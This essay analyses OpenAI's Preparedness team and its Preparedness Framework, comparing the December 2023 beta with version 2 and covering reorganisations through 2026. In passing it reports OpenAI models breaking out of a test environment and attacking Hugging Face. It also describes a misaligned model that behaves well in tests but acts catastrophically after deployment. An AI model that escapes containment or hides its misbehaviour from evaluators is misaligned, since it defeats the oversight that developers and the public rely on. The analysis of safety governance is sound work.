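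On the other hand, a tester who gets around a safeguard knows best how it failed, and can help fix it immediately if the same group handles testing and safeguards. Separate teams may also build the same tests. Madry had argued in his December talk that good measurement was not enough, because by the time the company discovered a model doing something very bad, it might be too late to act.

A team separate from development can also get too little time, as the single week for GPT-4o's final tests suggests. Mark Chen, an OpenAI executive, made a similar argument in July 2026, when the company brought safety and research closer together. In a note to staff quoted by The Next Web, he called for safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The drawback is that safety staff may then answer to the people responsible for finishing the model.

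A combined group is defensible if someone outside it checks its risk ratings. The beta Preparedness Framework gave that job to the Safety Advisory Group, outside auditors and the board. But OpenAI's leadership appointed the advisory group, and the company reported no independent audit of GPT-4o, so these checks looked weak just as OpenAI came to depend on them more.

The overlap also continued after Weng's tenure. The Next Web reported that Johannes Heidecke, who succeeded her as head of Safety Systems in 2024, also covered preparedness evaluations. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, described the teams similarly during the 2026 Musk trial. According to techyes.pages.dev's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he said Safety Systems works on both guardrails and evaluations, while Preparedness handles the framework.

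### The team after Madry

Candela announced on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had moved three weeks earlier to a team working on healthcare uses of AI, as an "intern". An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread preparedness work across several teams.

OpenAI seems to have had no head of preparedness for the next ten months. It advertised the job in December 2025 at a base salary of up to $555,000, and Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that he had filled it, according to Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. The new head, Dylan Scandinaro, had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman calling him "by far the best candidate".

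Scandinaro held the post for about six months. Heidecke left in July 2026, and Jackson Chen (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace him. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

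Summarising the Financial Times report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and that "no single team now holds the whole picture". Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* says OpenAI linked the change to its planned stock market listing. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study AI systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

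OpenAI denied the central claim, with a spokesperson telling Constantin's publication, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The publication admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. OpenAI gave ETV Bharat the same statement for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). It said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. When Constantin updated her article on 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

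Constantin pointed out that nobody disputed the division by subject. The disagreement is about whether several specialists who report to the same executive still make up one team. They could if somebody regularly combines their findings, which matters because a model that is good at both hacking and AI research may be more dangerous than either result suggests. In the arrangement OpenAI described, Jain is the first person who receives all the findings, and as head of safety he presumably has much else to oversee.

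## The framework's wording up to its first revision in April 2025

OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, almost sixteen months after the beta. It seems to have kept the beta's wording unchanged until then, including when it dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024 and reassigned Madry that July.

### Evidence that the text stayed the same

A copy of the beta from 24 November 2024 is still dated 18 December 2023. The date alone is weak evidence that the wording hadn't changed, because OpenAI had earlier added the framework's new name to its October 2023 summit update without changing that page's date. AGORA's archive record, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, also gives 18 December 2023, but AGORA had kept the original date for the edited October page too.

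The contents of the November copy are better evidence. In it, OpenAI still listed Superalignment among its teams, did not mention the board committee it had formed in May, and wrote that it was "creating" a Safety Advisory Group that had already reviewed GPT-4o. Anyone who edited the document that summer would probably have corrected at least one of these.

Quotations from the beta support the same conclusion. The November copy contains, word for word, the sentence on "dependable evidence" of alignment that a commentator quoted in December 2023. It also matches the beta's wording on audits and fine-tuned test models, which AI Lab Watch quoted when it compared the two versions after the revision. If OpenAI had changed the alignment sentence in May or July 2024, it would have had to restore the original words by November.

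In February 2025, OpenAI linked to the beta as its current framework. It called the next document "Version 2", and that document's change log lists no earlier revision. The main provisions therefore very likely stayed the same through the events of 2024, though OpenAI could have made small edits to passages that nobody quoted.

In the beta, OpenAI called its risk thresholds "speculative" and intended to update the section on risk categories frequently, but it did not revise the framework until April 2025.

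### How OpenAI could amend the beta

Any team could propose a change, but OpenAI required a written case with the new wording and a summary of the evidence for and against the change. Under the usual process, the Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the case, Leadership made a decision, and the board could reverse it.

The requirement to present evidence against a proposed change was useful because a team that wanted a weaker rule had to write down why weakening it might be a mistake. But Leadership could make decisions without the advisory group, including decisions about the framework itself.

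OpenAI also did not have to tell the public about changes, so it could have raised a threshold without any outsider knowing. The voluntary Seoul commitments of May 2024 called for public explanations of such changes, but they only partly filled this gap.

The only known result of the procedure is version 2. OpenAI included its reasons and a list of changes, but no evidence against any of the changes. It did not say who had proposed them or whether the directors had reviewed them. Staff could also have proposed amendments in May or July 2024 and had them rejected without outsiders hearing of it.

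In version 2, the advisory group still reviews proposals and Leadership still decides. OpenAI dropped the rule that any team could submit a case, along with the requirement to summarise the evidence on both sides. It added a requirement for a review at least once a year, which does not have to lead to a new text.

### The two versions compared

The table covers the provisions that the events of 2023 and 2024 touched.

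| Provision | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's power over decisions | May reverse them or order a different course | The same | Kept |
| Safety and Security Committee | Did not yet exist | Reviews decisions and can demand information | Added |
| Documents for directors | Arrive without the directors having to ask | No such promise | Dropped |
| Advisory group appointments | Leadership appoints, in consultation with the board | Leadership appoints | Reworded |
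| Superalignment team | Named twice as an example of a contributing team | Not named | Dropped |
| Evidence of alignment | "Dependable evidence" at critical risk | Safeguards against misaligned models, starting at High in cybersecurity for large-scale internal use | Reworded |
| Preparedness team | Runs tests, forecasts risks and maintains the framework | Not named | Dropped |
| Monthly report | Goes to the advisory group, Leadership and the board | Reports on each covered deployment go to the advisory group | Dropped |
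| Persuasion | Tracked category | Outside the framework | Dropped |
| Deployment limit | Medium or below after mitigation | High-capability models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Reworded |
| Development limit | High or below after mitigation | Critical models need safeguards during development; work halts until OpenAI has defined them | Reworded |
| Outside audits | Promised, at a frequency the advisory group sets | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it | Reworded |
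| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | No rule | Dropped |

### Directors, staff and alignment

Version 2 kept the directors' power but dropped the requirement to send them information automatically, which was the part of the beta most relevant to the crisis of November 2023. The committee can still demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for. In practice the directors may learn as much as before, because OpenAI promised in September 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on every major release, although the framework does not include that promise.

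Version 2 also leaves the committee's power unclear. OpenAI wrote that the committee can review decisions but that "the Board" may reverse them, and it defined "the Board" as the full board of directors, which includes Altman. It did not repeat its statement from two months earlier that the committee could delay a release. It also did not give the committee approval over the criteria for launching models, a power included in the September plan.

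Version 2 of the framework barely mentions the Preparedness team. Under the beta, that team could request a fast track in an emergency, but OpenAI now wrote that "we can request" one. The advisory group oversees the framework together with the head of the company's safety organisation. This matches the reorganisation that a spokesperson described that April. According to a disputed report, OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. Doing so would have broken the beta's commitment to a dedicated team, but version 2 contains no such commitment.

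OpenAI's change log does not mention the loss of the team, the monthly report, the directors' documents or the board's say in appointments. OpenAI introduced the log as a list of "key changes" and so did not claim it was complete, but someone who read only the log would miss most of the changes to the board's position.

The rules on alignment became more detailed after the team most suited to applying them had gone. OpenAI listed five claims that could show a misaligned model would not cause severe harm:

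- it cannot carry out the harmful task on its own;
- it applies human values even in new situations;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out;
- people and other AI systems would catch it in time;
- the system around it gives it no way to act.

One claim may be enough if it covers every plausible route to the harm. AI Lab Watch thought this much better than the beta's single sentence, and welcomed the attention to models that OpenAI uses internally. But it objected that OpenAI seemed willing to accept good behaviour in tests, or even the record of earlier models, as proof of alignment. A model that took catastrophic actions only rarely might take none during testing but some after deployment. Finding better evidence had been Superalignment's job, and OpenAI did not assign that work to any team in version 2.

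### Release and development

OpenAI removed the levels "low" and "medium", explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. Although medium had been the framework's deployment limit and OpenAI had published a medium rating for GPT-4o, that rating had not required the company to do anything, because only higher levels triggered safeguards.

The larger change is in how OpenAI judges safeguards. Suppose a model is rated High in cybersecurity. Under the beta, OpenAI had to repeat its tests on the model with its safeguards in place and get a result of Medium or lower before releasing it. Under version 2, the model stays at High, and OpenAI assesses each safeguard separately, for example by paying outsiders to try to get past the model's refusals. OpenAI can release the model if the advisory group is satisfied and Leadership agrees.

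OpenAI called the old method "flawed", and AI Lab Watch agreed, because a safeguard that works when someone asks a dangerous question may fail against a user who tries hard to get round it. The new method requires more relevant evidence. How much evidence is enough is less clear, since the company only has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and AI Lab Watch complained that one could say this of any dangerous ability. The beta had much the same weakness because it lacked pass marks.

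Version 2 made the development rule stricter on paper. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the critical level until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. This was closer to what Mowshowitz had wanted in 2023, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing that standard itself.

OpenAI also dropped its rule to retest a model whenever effective compute more than doubled. It can still choose to test a model during development if its forecasts justify doing so, but a fixed trigger would have been easier to check.

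### Persuasion, audits and drills

Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put the removal of persuasion, GPT-4o's highest-rated category, in its headline. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

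OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or irreversible. It did not say which of these criteria persuasion does not meet, but pointed to its definition of severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the beta framework, in which OpenAI called a model with critical persuasive ability "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible is a better reason to exclude persuasion, since opinions usually change slowly and other people can argue back.

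In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument for removing persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that much of the response has to come from society, but not that society could cope with a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. AI Lab Watch thought the removal was right, though it worried somewhat about models that manipulate or deceive. The two critics differ less than they seem to, because Mowshowitz's strongest case concerns extreme abilities, while OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4o measured ordinary shifts in political opinion. OpenAI could have met his objection by making persuasion a research category, a new classification for risks that it studies without setting thresholds. It did this with nuclear and radiological weapons.

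AI Lab Watch judged the new wording on audits "weaker but more honest" and claimed that OpenAI had ignored the old promise. No audit of GPT-4o was reported, which fits the claim, though it was not necessarily a breach. Version 2 does require regular outside security audits for High-capability models, but those would check protection against theft, not the risk ratings.

OpenAI said it was giving drills a lower priority because continuous attempts to break its safeguards were a more durable approach. Such attempts can reveal weak safeguards, but they do not rehearse how managers would respond to an emergency, which was the purpose of the drills. OpenAI did not say whether it had ever held a drill.

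### Why the revision came nine months after Madry left

OpenAI gave four reasons for the revision and did not mention its leadership changes in any of them. It said that future models would need safeguards that took more planning, and that tests had to be quicker because better models were coming out more often. It also said that more companies were building advanced AI, which made it important to share methods, and that it had learned from a year of experience.

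These reasons explain what the revision says better than why it came out in April 2025. Reasoning models such as o1 can gain new abilities with less additional training, which makes a testing rule tied to training compute less useful and supports the case for automated tests. By April 2025 OpenAI had also published test results for six systems, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, so it had much more evidence than when it wrote the beta framework.

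Much of the gap was probably ordinary delay. The beta set no deadline for a revision, and OpenAI said that none of its models had yet been capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. If so, the limits had never forced it to hold back a release, and it could take its time over the revision. The Safety and Security Committee had recommended a single safety framework in September 2024, and by February 2025 OpenAI was working on the revision.

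Competition influenced the text more clearly. A new clause on "marginal risk" allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the other developer. AI Lab Watch liked the promise to announce any adjustment but did not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger. Rivals also influenced the document in a less worrying way. OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports resembled Anthropic's, and that a recent framework from Meta had partly informed its five criteria.

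New leadership is the hardest explanation to test. There is no public evidence that Madry's or Candela's departure delayed or prompted the revision. Candela, who had taken over Preparedness with Weng, moved to healthcare work only weeks before the revision appeared. A change of management could explain why version 2 no longer names the team, and a new head might well have wanted time before rewriting Madry's rules.

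### The rewrite of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on how it complies with California and European Union laws, and said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. On 18 August, it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after its Astra model had come close to the critical level in cybersecurity and another model had broken into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated to December 2023. That is fair for the basic design, in which dangerous abilities trigger safeguards and Leadership makes the decisions, but OpenAI had replaced much of the wording in 2025.

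The rewrite was later than OpenAI had expected. In version 2, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, but by August it thought Astra might already have reached it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, reports that the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

No third version seems to have appeared by 18 November 2026, when OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* states that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's judgements about whether a model's protections are sufficient. Under version 2, the group reviews every deployment the framework covers.
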